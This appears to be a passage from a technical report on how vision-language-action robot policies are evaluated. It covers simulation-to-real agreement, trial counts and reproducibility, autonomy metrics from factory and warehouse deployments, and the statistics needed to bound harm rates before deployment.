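The researchers tested SureSim on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They scored progress instead of success and used 60 matched settings each time:

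| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Simulation saves fewer real trials than the variances suggest, partly because SureSim's confidence intervals come with a guarantee that holds even for small samples. The last row excludes the hardest starting position. Without it, π0's average progress score was 98% on the robot and 93% in the simulator. The averages were close, but the few remaining failures on the robot were not the ones the simulator predicted. A simulator may therefore save the fewest real trials when a policy is already reliable.

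The guarantee also requires the additional simulated settings to come from the same population as the real ones. The researchers had too few models of real objects, so they took about 2,100 others from a public collection. π0's average simulated score was 82% on the matched objects and 77% on the additional ones. The formula therefore lowers its estimated real score from 82.5% to about 78%, based on objects that nobody had tested on the robot. The lower estimate is correct only if the larger collection represents the objects of interest.

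### Harm that rarely happens

When Li and colleagues tested the earliest RT-1 checkpoint on drawers, the operators stopped after two real trials because the policy might damage the robot. In the simulator, the same checkpoint completed 14% of the drawer trials. A weak but harmless policy could get the same score, so the risk of damage can't be inferred from it.

Close agreement between simulated and real success rates is also weak evidence that a simulator calculates forces correctly. In SIMPLER, Li and colleagues varied the simulated can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight, and the correlation with the real results stayed between 0.96 and 0.99. This makes SIMPLER convenient for ranking policies, since nobody has to measure friction precisely. But whether a gripper cracks a glass depends on these same properties. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that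 their simulator does not capture soft objects or the full complexity of friction and force. RoboLab records when the robot drops an object, grasps the wrong one or hits something with its gripper, but it does not compare how often these events happen in the simulator and on a real robot.

Such a comparison would be difficult for rare events anyway. If a policy causes serious damage once in 10,000 trials, 500 real trials will contain no such event 95% of the time, which leaves nothing to compare with the simulation. SureSim doesn't solve this problem. After 60 matched trials with no real or simulated damage, damage that the simulator fails to reproduce could still occur in up to 4.9% of trials (one-sided 95% bound), and a million more simulations would not lower that figure.

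Simulation can still find dangerous behavior without putting anyone at risk. The Gemini Robotics Team used its video model to search for such behavior in generated scenes that paired a hazard, such as a knife or a hot object, with an ambiguous request. The team kept only scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the request, watched what the policy did, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviors on real robots. Each confirmed example gives developers a specific problem to fix. The examples don't show how often the policy causes harm, because the team chose the scenes for their hazards. A search that found nothing wouldn't show that the policy is safe either, because the video model might generate a harmless outcome where a real knife would cut someone.

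## Reporting, replication and reproducibility

Developers rarely state how precise their success rates are. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 robot-learning papers from 2023 to 2025, including those that introduced RT-2, OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, GR00T N1 and SmolVLA. Most used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Arkhangelskiy found one exception outside those 13, the Toyota Research Institute's study of pretraining.

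An October 2026 review by Abuelsamen covers 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands, though only some of the papers use VLA models. Of the 89 papers that report experiments on a real robot, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among those that give a number per condition, the most common is 10. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onward give a trial count, up from three fifths of earlier papers, but the counts themselves have not grown. Abuelsamen may have missed some counts, so the share of papers without one could be a little lower. The papers are also hard to compare, because no two of the 98 that state a success criterion use the same one.

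### A reporting checklist

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, list what researchers should report about tests on real robots. Their own experiments supply most of the reasons:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact criterion for success, and for each step | A robot poured ice into a sink, then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the authors called this a failure and a third called it a success. |
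| The number of trials in each condition | With 15 successes in 18 trials for one policy and 11 in 17 for another, there is still an 11% chance that the second is better. Ten times as many trials with the same rates would settle it. |
| When the trials took place, and whether the policies alternated | Light and other conditions change between sessions. |
| The starting states, and how they relate to the training data | Two shirt-folding policies always succeeded from three of the five starting states and mostly failed from a fourth. |
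| A statistical analysis | A single percentage hides the uncertainty. |
| Common and surprising failures | One policy served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped it every time. |

They also recommend that the person who designed the robot's task write the success criterion before the trials, and that someone else score them. A scorer who has to ask what the criterion means has found an ambiguity in it. The person who recorded the demonstrations shouldn't score either, because they know how to arrange the objects so that the robot succeeds.

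Abuelsamen points out that the checklist sets no minimum number of trials. Researchers could run eight trials per policy, follow every item on the checklist, and still be unable to tell two policies apart.

The Toyota study follows nearly all of the checklist and comes from the same institute as most of the checklist's authors. Other researchers have adopted parts of it. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives the number of successes and a Wilson interval for each task. *PriorVLA* (2026) states its criteria and trial counts, and counts a collision, a safety stop or human help as a failure. But on LIBERO it reports the best of several checkpoints, which inflates the score. *NoTVLA* (2025) reports 20 real trials per task but omits the intervals "to keep the reporting compact", although it acknowledges that they would be wide. Readers can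 calculate the intervals from the counts, so leaving them out matters less than leaving out the trial count.

### Running the same checkpoint again

Other researchers can try to confirm a result by running the same code and checkpoint to see whether they get the same score, by rebuilding the physical setup in another laboratory, or by testing whether the finding holds on other robots and tasks. A result may pass one of these checks and fail another.

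Running the same checkpoint is easiest in simulation, but even there it can go badly wrong. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, built software that connects VLA models to 14 simulated benchmarks, and tried to reproduce published scores for six models. Some of the settings they needed were undocumented, and a single wrong one could ruin the score:

| Model and benchmark | Setting | Score when right | Score when wrong |
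|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO | which source the robot's own state comes from | 98% | 42% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long | formula for converting rotations | 95% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | the same formula | 97% | 83% |
| GR00T N1.6, SIMPLER | the gripper's pose, which the official simulator does not supply | 60% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | cropping the edges of the camera image | 76% | about 73% |

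None of these errors stops the program. The robot still moves, and its failures look like those of a weak model. Choi and colleagues found the errors only by comparing intermediate values with those in the original code. Researchers who want to show that their own model is better have little incentive to check a competitor's low score that carefully, so a low score reported by outsiders may reflect a setup error.

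With the right settings, Choi and colleagues came within 2.1 percentage points of the published LIBERO score for all six models. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's developers reported 97.1%, and Choi and colleagues measured 96.7%. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) also reports 96.7%, and Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, came within two points of the published results. Public code and checkpoints made all three reproductions possible.

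On SIMPLER, two of the three models fell further short, GR00T N1.6 by 8 points and DB-CogACT by 6. DB-CogACT's test has only 24 trials on each of four tasks, so its shortfall could be due to chance.

Scores also vary between testers who do everything right. The published LIBERO score for π0.5 is 96.9%, but *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* reports 96.2%, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5%, and Choi and colleagues measured 97.7%. A new model that beats one of these scores by one percentage point may therefore be no better than π0.5. Even the same tester can't repeat a run exactly. When Li, Tan and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, 4% of the trials ended differently because the graphics processor rounds numbers slightly differently under load.

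The public checkpoint is sometimes not the one that produced the published score. According to *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, SmolVLA's public LIBERO checkpoint had an eighth of the training used for the published result, and it scored 76% instead of 87%. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) acknowledges that nobody recorded the random seeds for its tests, so the methods it compares may have faced different starting states. Benchmarks can also contain errors. LIBERO-PRO had faulty instruction files, and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected evaluation.

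Even if others can reproduce a checkpoint's score, they may not be able to train the model again from its description. Abuelsamen compared papers on robot hands with their released code and found contradictions in 8 of 63 cases. In one, the paper gives a weight for the object's rotation in the training reward, but the code sets that term to zero. In another, an author confirmed that the code was correct and the paper was wrong.

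### Rebuilding a test in another laboratory

A physical test depends on details that shared files don't capture, such as the exact height of a camera. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that other laboratories can copy for about $1,050. The setup consists of an SO-101 arm, two cameras, household and toy objects, and a photographer's light box that encloses the workspace and keeps the lighting constant. Users align the cameras by overlaying the live image on a reference image and checking the position of a printed marker. The same overlay shows where to put the objects before each trial. A calibration step corrects for differences between the motors of individual arms.

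The test has ten tasks, including folding a towel, opening a toy oven and pressing a button a given number of times. Huang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each for fine-tuning. They then had somebody with no experience of the benchmark build a second copy at another location, and ran the same trained policies there:

| Policy | Familiar tasks, original | Familiar tasks, copy | Altered tasks, original | Altered tasks, copy |
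|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28% | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 40% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| π0 | 56% | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 68% | 73% | 67% |
| Average | 49% | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The policies rank in the same order on both setups. This is encouraging because all the demonstrations came from the original arm, and the policies still worked on another one. But each familiar-task score comes from 25 trials and each altered-task score from 15. If the trials were independent, the margin of error for the difference between the two setups' average scores would be about 14 points on familiar tasks and about 18 on altered tasks. The experiment rules out a large discrepancy between the setups but not a moderate one.

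Huang and colleagues also chose the tasks that had gone best on the original setup. Some of those had probably gone well partly by luck, so we would expect slightly lower scores on the copy even if the two setups were identical. A stronger test would use several copies, built by laboratories unconnected to the designers, and enough trials to detect a difference of 10 points.

### Why the same policy scores differently

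Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, they ran it again from the same starting states, and it failed all 8 trials. If nothing relevant had changed, chance would produce such a split only about 0.2% of the time. Matching the starting states allowed them to detect the change, but they did not identify its cause.

Camera position is often suspected when results differ between laboratories, because a policy learns to link places in the image with movements of the arm. *Cross-View Action Consistency* tested a policy on three tasks with a real robot. The policy succeeded in 80 of 90 trials with camera positions from its training and 48 of 90 with three new ones. The effect depended on the task. With new positions, the robot's success at taking headphones off a stand fell from 25 of 30 trials to 5 of 30, but it still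 closed a laptop lid in 26 of 30. A training method designed to reduce this sensitivity raised the total with new positions to 67 of 90. A laboratory that bumps a camera or replaces its mount may therefore get a different score for the same policy.

Lighting also changes the image, by moving shadows and shifting colors, which is why VLA-REPLICA uses a light box.

The robot also changes over time. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) had a WidowX arm try to open a drawer 450 times over about 11 hours. The success rate stayed within 10 percentage points for the first 350 trials and then fell, which they attribute to overheating motors. They now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. Gripper wear is slower and harder to notice. As rubber fingertips become smooth, an object can slip from a grasp that used to hold it, even though the camera images and the policy's movements are unchanged.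 Counting trials since the fingertips were last replaced and repeating a standard grasp test would help reveal this wear.

Resetting the scene by hand adds variation in the starting states. The two shirt-folding policies in the checklist study had success rates of 72% and 80% from the same set of starting states. If the evaluator had happened to give one policy more of the easy states, that policy could have looked far better than the other.

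Latency, the delay between taking a picture and acting on it, depends on the computer and the network as well as the model. Wang and colleagues measured 19 to 59 milliseconds per prediction for six models, a range that partly reflects differences in the software used to run them. In simulation the delay usually has no effect, because the simulator waits for the policy. In the real world, a rolling mug keeps moving during the delay, so a laboratory with a slower computer may see more missed grasps with the same checkpoint. The delay matters little if the mug is standing still.

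### Replacing the people who reset and score

Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval to automate repeated tests. After each trial, a vision-language model uses the camera image to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They fine-tuned this model on about 1,000 images of successes and failures. A second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, then puts the objects back. The software checks whether the reset worked, restarts failed motors, and messages a person if it can't fix a problem. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

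The AutoEval paper compares its system with tests run by people, using six policies and five tasks with 50 trials each. The results had an average correlation of 0.94 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.015, so AutoEval almost never put policies with clearly different success rates in the wrong order. Simulation was less reliable. According to Abuelsamen's account of the data, a policy succeeded on one task in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones.

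In a 24-hour test, one station ran about 850 trials and needed human help three times. Distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes 356 trials per policy, so at that rate the station could compare two policies in less than a day.

AutoEval makes errors that can favor a policy. In a check of 50 trials with a toy eggplant that belonged in a sink, the reset failed three times and the system wrongly recorded successes. It also repeats any trial in which a motor fails and excludes the failed attempt from the success rate. Many of these failures happen because the arm hits something hard. If a policy slams the gripper into the sink and a motor fails, the policy gets another attempt, whereas PriorVLA's rules would count the collision as a failure. AutoEval reports the number of motor resets separately, and that number is useful alongside the success rate for judging safety.

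AutoEval also addresses the problem of rebuilding a setup. Two of its stations are open to outside researchers, who connect their policy over the internet, so everyone can use the same robot. But the lighting is constant and there are only a few tasks, so a good score is weak evidence of how a policy would do on other tables or in other rooms. Zhou and colleagues also expect room-sized tests with mobile robots to be harder to automate, since the system would have to restore a whole room and might not be able to detect whether the task was done.

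### Whether the finding holds elsewhere

A result can be reproduced exactly and still hold on only one benchmark. Choi and colleagues collected published scores for more than 509 models on 17 simulated benchmarks. They found that 81% of the models had been tested on only one benchmark and 6% on three or more. Most claims that one model outperforms another have therefore never been tested on a different set of tasks.

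Results often change when researchers test the same models on a different benchmark or robot. Wang and colleagues ranked six systems on two tests of reworded instructions, and Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para. On physical robots, ACT did better than SmolVLA in Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking test, but SmolVLA did better in VLA-REPLICA, scoring 26% to ACT's 18% on the familiar tasks. With 50 trials each, that lead could be chance. The gap was wider on the altered tasks, at 30% to 8%. The two studies used different arms, tasks and training settings, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim about which model is better. RoboColosseum's rankings also agreed poorly from one robot to another.

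Broader findings replicate better. In the Toyota study, pretraining helped most when conditions changed. In VLA-REPLICA, which used a much cheaper robot and different models, the three best policies on both familiar and altered tasks were all pretrained VLA models, but X-VLA, which is also pretrained, scored only 14% on the familiar tasks. Agreement between such different experiments is better evidence for a general effect than a perfect repetition of either one.

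### Closed models and private test sites

Outsiders can't carry out most of these checks on π0.7, Helix 2.5 or the Gemini Robotics models, because they can't run the policies themselves. To repeat Figure's test in the 30 rented homes, they would also need access to those homes and the objects used there. Wang and colleagues had to leave out the DreamZero model because it had no public checkpoint. Choi and colleagues could cover only 11 of the 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks, because most models need separate fine-tuning for each benchmark and the checkpoints for the other seven combinations were not public.

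Companies have plausible reasons for keeping things private. Demonstrations are expensive, and a competitor could train on published ones. Recordings from homes show people's belongings and sometimes the people themselves. Published weights can't be withdrawn if somebody finds a dangerous use for them. These reasons apply to some kinds of release much more than to others:

| What the company could release | What outsiders could then check |
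|---|---|
| The outcome, home, time and number of interventions for each trial | confidence intervals, clustering and missing trials |
| Video of every trial | the scoring, and how the robot fails |
| Access to the policy through a server | success on tasks the company didn't choose |
| The model's weights | the same result years later, and what the policy relies on |
| The training data, or a way to search it | whether the test conditions were really new |

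A company could list the outcome of each trial without releasing demonstrations, weights or pictures of anybody's home. But the list would show customers and competitors where the robot fails, which may be why companies prefer to publish averages. Arkhangelskiy's project publishes synchronized video and sensor data for every trial, so anybody can dispute a score. A company that can't show video from private homes could instead let an independent observer attend and separately score a random sample of trials.

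## Records from robots at work

A trial usually lasts a few minutes, and then somebody resets the scene. A robot working for a paying customer has to keep going for a whole shift with whatever shirts or parts arrive next, and people have to fix its mistakes before they reach the customer. A few companies have published figures from such work, and the longest record described here covers about 1,250 hours. The companies use different measures, and a robot can appear nearly independent or in constant need of help from the same log, depending on the measure.

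### Three measures from one log

The autonomy rate is the share of operating time during which the robot works without human control, though some companies may instead count the share of items or tasks it finishes without help. An intervention occurs when a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot, and its frequency is measured in interventions per hour. Mean time between failures is the operating time divided by the number of failures. Engineers mostly use it for breakdowns such as a burnt-out motor, but it can cover any event they define as a failure.

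In this invented example, a robot folds 240 garments in an eight-hour shift, in eight loads of 30:

| Event | Number | Length of each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote operator corrects a grasp or a fold | 54 | 20 seconds | 18 minutes |
| A worker restarts an overheated motor | 2 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

The interventions affect 48 of the garments, with at least one in every load. All of the following figures are correct:

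| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Autonomy rate by time | 95% |
| Autonomy rate by garment | 80% |
| Autonomy rate by load | 0% |
| Interventions per hour | 7 |
| Mean time between motor failures | 4 hours |
| Mean time between interventions | 8.6 minutes |

The autonomy rate by time is high because most corrections are short. The rate equals 1 − λd, where λ is the number of interventions per hour and d is their average length in hours. A robot with an autonomy rate of 92% could need help almost ten times an hour for 30 seconds each time, or about once an hour for five minutes. A remote operator who watches several robots may not mind the short corrections, but the only employee in a shop would find it hard to do anything else.

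The figures can also leave out waiting time. If the robot in the example stands still for 40 seconds before the remote operator responds to each call, it loses another 36 minutes. A company that subtracts only the time under human control would still report 95%.

### Folding laundry and packing orders

Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model to fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes the 92% figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes the measure as the percentage of total time that the robot works autonomously, so it doesn't mean the robot folded 92% of the garments by itself. At that rate, about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day would not be autonomous.

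Weave's remote specialists step in when the robot needs help making a presentable fold, and the company counts their interventions per full laundry load. Readers can't convert this into interventions per hour without knowing how long a load takes. The count also depends on the specialists' standards, since one person may correct a crooked sleeve that another would accept.

Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned to fold laundry. Adding Weave's own data to the pretraining reduced interventions by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. This shows the value of data from the same kind of work, but the comparison doesn't test how well the model folds laundry without such data.

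The other partner, Ultra, runs robots that pack online orders in warehouses. Physical Intelligence shows one continuous recording of a full shift and reports "96.4% autonomy", but doesn't define the percentage for this case. If the percentage refers to time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it refers to items, and the robot packed the 165 items per hour that RoboHorizon reports, people helped with about 48 of 1,320 items.

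Ultra also measures success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, and finds that π0.6 does better than π0.5. When the robot makes a mistake, a person intervenes so that the order is still packed correctly. Customers therefore see the combined reliability of the robot and its human helpers, which can be much higher than the policy's own success rate.

A warehouse manager can interpret throughput, the number of items finished per hour, more easily than a success rate. At 165 items per hour, the robot takes about 22 seconds per item. That time includes any pauses and repeated grasps if Ultra counts the whole shift. A trial that ends at the first mistake can't measure the time a robot loses recovering from mistakes. Reports of throughput should include how many items needed human help, because a remote operator who finishes the difficult ones raises the total.

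### Loading sheet metal at BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company's Figure 02 humanoid picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. Over more than 1,250 operating hours, it loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part.

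BMW Group gives the same totals and describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday within a ten-month period. But 1,250 hours fill only 125 such shifts, or 25 weeks, so the robots can't have worked this schedule for the whole period. The remaining weeks may have gone into setup and testing. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until sometime in March 2025 a robot practiced only outside production hours.

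Figure set three targets for the work:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | more than 99% per shift |
| Times a person has to pause or reset the robot | none per shift |

The company published the targets but not how often the robots met them. The robots handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which is 72 parts an hour, or roughly one three-part cycle every 150 seconds. The target was 84 seconds, but the robots may have spent much of the time waiting for the production line, so this estimate does not show that they worked too slowly.

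At the same pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles. A robot that barely met the 99% target would misplace parts in two or three of them, so it could avoid interventions only by correcting those errors itself. Figure's count of interventions would show whether it did.

The long operation revealed wear and design problems that short trials would probably have missed. The forearm was the most frequent source of hardware failures because it had to fit many moving parts, cables and electronics into a small space and get rid of their heat. Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next robot, Figure 03. The company describes the number of hardware failures as minimal. Five failures would mean one every 250 hours and 25 would mean one every 50 hours, a large difference for a factory that has to keep a technician available.

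The record is weaker evidence about VLA models, since Figure does not say that one controlled the robots. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the successor project in the same plant, where Figure 03 uses a VLA model, Helix 02, to take parts out of containers, put them into a cart in the order the assembly line needs them, and pull the cart. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, expects this kind of work to be useful in many other places. Neither account gives a success rate or a number of interventions.

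BMW also changed the factory for the robot, adding barriers and partitions and improving the 5G coverage, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*. BMW Group concludes that humanoid robots can do such work safely, but that conclusion applies to a robot in a prepared workplace. If barriers keep people out of reach, the robot won't hit anyone even if its policy swings a metal panel in the wrong direction. The absence of injuries would then be evidence that the whole arrangement works, but very little evidence of how the policy behaves near people.

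### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 96% for its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. The model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. According to Infobae, the robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each vehicle required. The test took place on active production lines, and Google DeepMind presents it as a pilot.

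*Mercedes-Benz Aktie*, an article for investors, reports that the announcement contains no quantities, so the number of attempts is unknown. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the Wilson interval would be 87–99%, and with 960 in 1,000 it would be 95–97%. Clustering by bin or shift would widen both intervals.

The success rate also depends on whether an attempt means one bracket or a whole tray. Suppose a tray holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If the robot places 96% of brackets correctly, only about 66% of trays will be free of errors. If it fills 96% of trays correctly, its success rate for single brackets is about 99.6%. A factory would have to fix about one tray in three in the first case and one in 25 in the second.

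*Mercedes-Benz Aktie* argues that four errors in a hundred are too many for regular production, because a person has to correct them or the line stops. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said closing the remaining gap would be difficult. In the same article, Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics group, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks. If so, a factory that requires 99.9% accuracy may get a more specialized policy, and its success rate will be an even poorer guide to what the general model can do elsewhere.

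Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly during a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory, Infobae reports. This would be evidence of generalization if the training data came from other places. But Apptronik says its robots also collect data at customers' sites, including Mercedes-Benz, both under remote control and while working autonomously, and that this data is used to train the Gemini Robotics models. It doesn't say whether any of the data came from the two production lines in the test, so it is unclear whether the 96% was measured in a new workplace or in one that had supplied training data.

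### Why long records are weak evidence of generalization

An operating record has an advantage over almost every trial in this report because no tester chooses the objects. In a laundromat, the robot has to fold whatever customers bring in, including stained shirts, children's trousers and sweaters with unusual collars. A complete log is therefore a good sample of the work in that laundromat, including awkward items that a developer might not have thought to test.

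The factory records cover only one BMW plant and two Mercedes-Benz plants, which are not a sample of other workplaces. As with homes, the number of sites matters more here than the number of attempts. BMW also started in a favorable place, the body shop, which it says it selected because the shop was already highly automated and its employees had experience with new technology.

Many operating records also become less useful as tests of generalization over time, because the companies keep training on them. Physical Intelligence reports that interventions at Ultra's customers generate data for the next version of the model. After a few months, a robot may rarely encounter anything in a customer's warehouse that is missing from its training data. Its autonomy rate could then rise solely because the model has trained on more data from that site.

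Ultra could produce much better evidence as it expands. It says that its robots begin useful work at a new workstation within hours and that it is moving toward hundreds of deployments. If it recorded first-shift results at every new site, before training on any data from that site, it would have a test of generalization across many real workplaces. Comparing the first shift with the tenth would also show how much each site's own data helps.

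When a person intervenes in a robot's work, the record can't show what would have happened otherwise. For example, if an operator stops a gripper that is pulling on a shirt, the log contains one intervention but not whether the robot would have let go or torn the fabric. Buyers of home robots will face the same problem. Market Business News notes that owners of 1X's NEO robot can schedule remote supervision by an expert for difficult chores, and that an assessment of the robot's autonomy has to take this help into account.

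Companies also decide which records to publish. Physical Intelligence does not say how it selected the warehouse shift with 96.4% autonomy. If a robot's autonomy rate averages 92% with a standard deviation of two percentage points across shifts, the best of 20 shifts will typically reach about 96%. A company can avoid this problem by publishing the results of every shift in a period it chose beforehand, including days when the robot was out of service.

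A developer and its customer can describe even the basic facts of a deployment differently. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" at BMW. BMW's spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot was working in the plant at any given time, and that it was practicing one task outside production hours. The later totals show that the project grew into real production work, but a reader who relied on Figure's description in February would have misunderstood it.

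### Records of injuries and damage

The published accounts from the laundromat, the warehouses and the car factories contain no counts of injuries, near misses or damaged goods. An intervention count is a poor substitute, because straightening a folded sleeve and stopping an arm moving toward someone's face each count as one intervention. A useful log would record what each intervention prevented, how fast the robot was moving, how close anyone was, and whether the robot stopped by itself.

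Official injury reports cover only some robot failures. In the United States, employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration or its state counterpart about work-related deaths and about injuries that lead to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. An employer might therefore have to report an incident in which a robot crushes a worker's hand, but not one in which it drops a metal panel beside the worker without injuring anyone.

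To calculate an injury rate for VLA models from such reports, investigators would need to know what kind of software controlled each robot and how many hours similar robots had worked near people. Figure's account of the first BMW deployment gives the operating hours, but not the type of controller or how long people were within the robot's reach.

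## What would be needed to infer safe deployment

A policy can do well in unfamiliar homes and still be dangerous to the people who live there. Gao, Gautam and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance when conditions change, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits. Trials of generalization measure robustness. To get from "the robot succeeds in new settings" to "the robot is safe to deploy", a company or regulator needs four more premises:

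1. The conditions of the test match the conditions of use.
2. The testers defined harmful outcomes in advance and recorded all of them.
3. They ran enough trials to detect harm at the rate that matters.
4. The robot, its policy and its surroundings will not change in ways that affect safety.

### Success and harm are separate outcomes

A robot can finish a task and hurt somebody, or fail without any consequences:

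| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finishes the task | It pours the tea and sets down the pot | It pours the tea and scalds the hand holding the cup |
| The robot fails | It stands still in front of the kettle | It drops the kettle on someone's foot |

The success rate is the share of trials in which the policy completes the task, and it doesn't measure how many trials cause harm. Suppose policy A finishes 60 of 100 tasks and stands still in the other 40, while policy B finishes 95 but scalds somebody in one of them. Policy B has the higher success rate, but many families would prefer policy A.

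A success rate puts an upper limit on the harm rate only if the testers count every harmful trial as a failure, so that the harm rate can't exceed the failure rate. This limit is too loose to be useful, because even a policy with a 99.9% success rate could harm somebody in one task out of 1,000.

Better generalization can also bring new hazards. A policy that can't operate a kettle won't pour boiling water on anyone. Once it can, its owner will have it make tea, and the number of burns may rise even though the policy has improved at every task.

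### Test conditions and records of harm

Home trials come closest to household use, but Figure's three tasks involved toys, towels and bedding, which are rarely hot, sharp or heavy. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning as the leading causes of preventable death in American homes. A robot can contribute to a fall by leaving a toy on the stairs, or to a poisoning by leaving a bottle of pills within a child's reach. Such accidents depend on unusual combinations of people and objects, so a random sample of ordinary evenings will contain few of them. Testers can stage dangerous situations, but to calculate a harm rate they also need to know how often each situation occurs in real homes.

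Factory records match the conditions of use better because the robot is already doing the job, but they reflect only that factory's conditions, including its barriers and trained staff.

The second premise does not hold for nearly all the published evidence. RoboColosseum's testers gave trials they cancelled for safety the same score as harmless failures, and companies' intervention counts don't show what each intervention prevented.

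Some harm also occurs after the trial has ended. If a robot wipes a counter but accidentally turns on the gas by brushing against a stove knob, the evaluator records a clean counter, and the gas may go unnoticed for an hour. Testers would have to inspect the room after each trial for hazards the robot created.

### How many harm-free trials are enough

Suppose that a robot harms somebody with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a harm-free record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

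(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation, called the rule of three, holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3.

The published accounts of Helix 2.5's 420 home trials give no count of harmful events. If there were none and the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be 3/420, or about 0.7% per trial. With a correlation of 0.2 between trials in the same home, the bound would rise to about 2.5%.

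A rate of 0.7% is far too high for a product. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each do 20 tasks a day performs 73 million tasks a year:

| Harm rate per task | Harms per year in the fleet | Harm-free trials needed to bound the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | about 520,000 | 420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 730 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 7 | 30 million |

Whether 730 harms a year would be acceptable depends on how severe they are, which could range from broken cups to burned children. It also depends on how often people hurt themselves or others doing the same chores, so a fair comparison would need injury rates per chore for both robots and people.

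A company could run 300,000 trials. At five minutes each, including the reset, they would take 25,000 robot-hours. RoboColosseum's network has more than 100 robots, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and 100 robots working eight hours a day would finish them in about a month. Completing them without a harmful event is harder. A policy whose true rate of harmful events is exactly one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of doing so. To have an 80% chance, its true rate must be no higher than about one in 1.3 million. If one harmful event occurs, the company needs about 474,000 trials in total to establish the same bound.

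The trials also have to cover many homes. Suppose a company runs all 300,000 trials in 100 randomly chosen homes and nobody gets hurt. By the rule of three, up to 3% of homes could still have some feature that makes the robot dangerous, such as a glass door it can't see. For a fleet of 10,000 robots, that would be 300 homes.

### Updates and shared failures

A harm-free record applies only to the version of the policy that produced it, and developers release new versions often. Retraining changes the whole network, so an update meant to make the robot fold straighter could also change how close its arm passes to someone's face. Gao, Gautam and colleagues therefore call for validating new weights before release.

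After updating a policy, developers may be able to reuse some of the evidence from the old version. They could feed recorded camera images to both versions and check that the new one outputs nearly the same movements. But small differences add up over a task and can take the robot into situations that the old version never encountered. Freezing the policy would preserve the evidence but leave known faults unfixed. Even then, the robot and its surroundings would change as gripper pads wear down and families buy new things.

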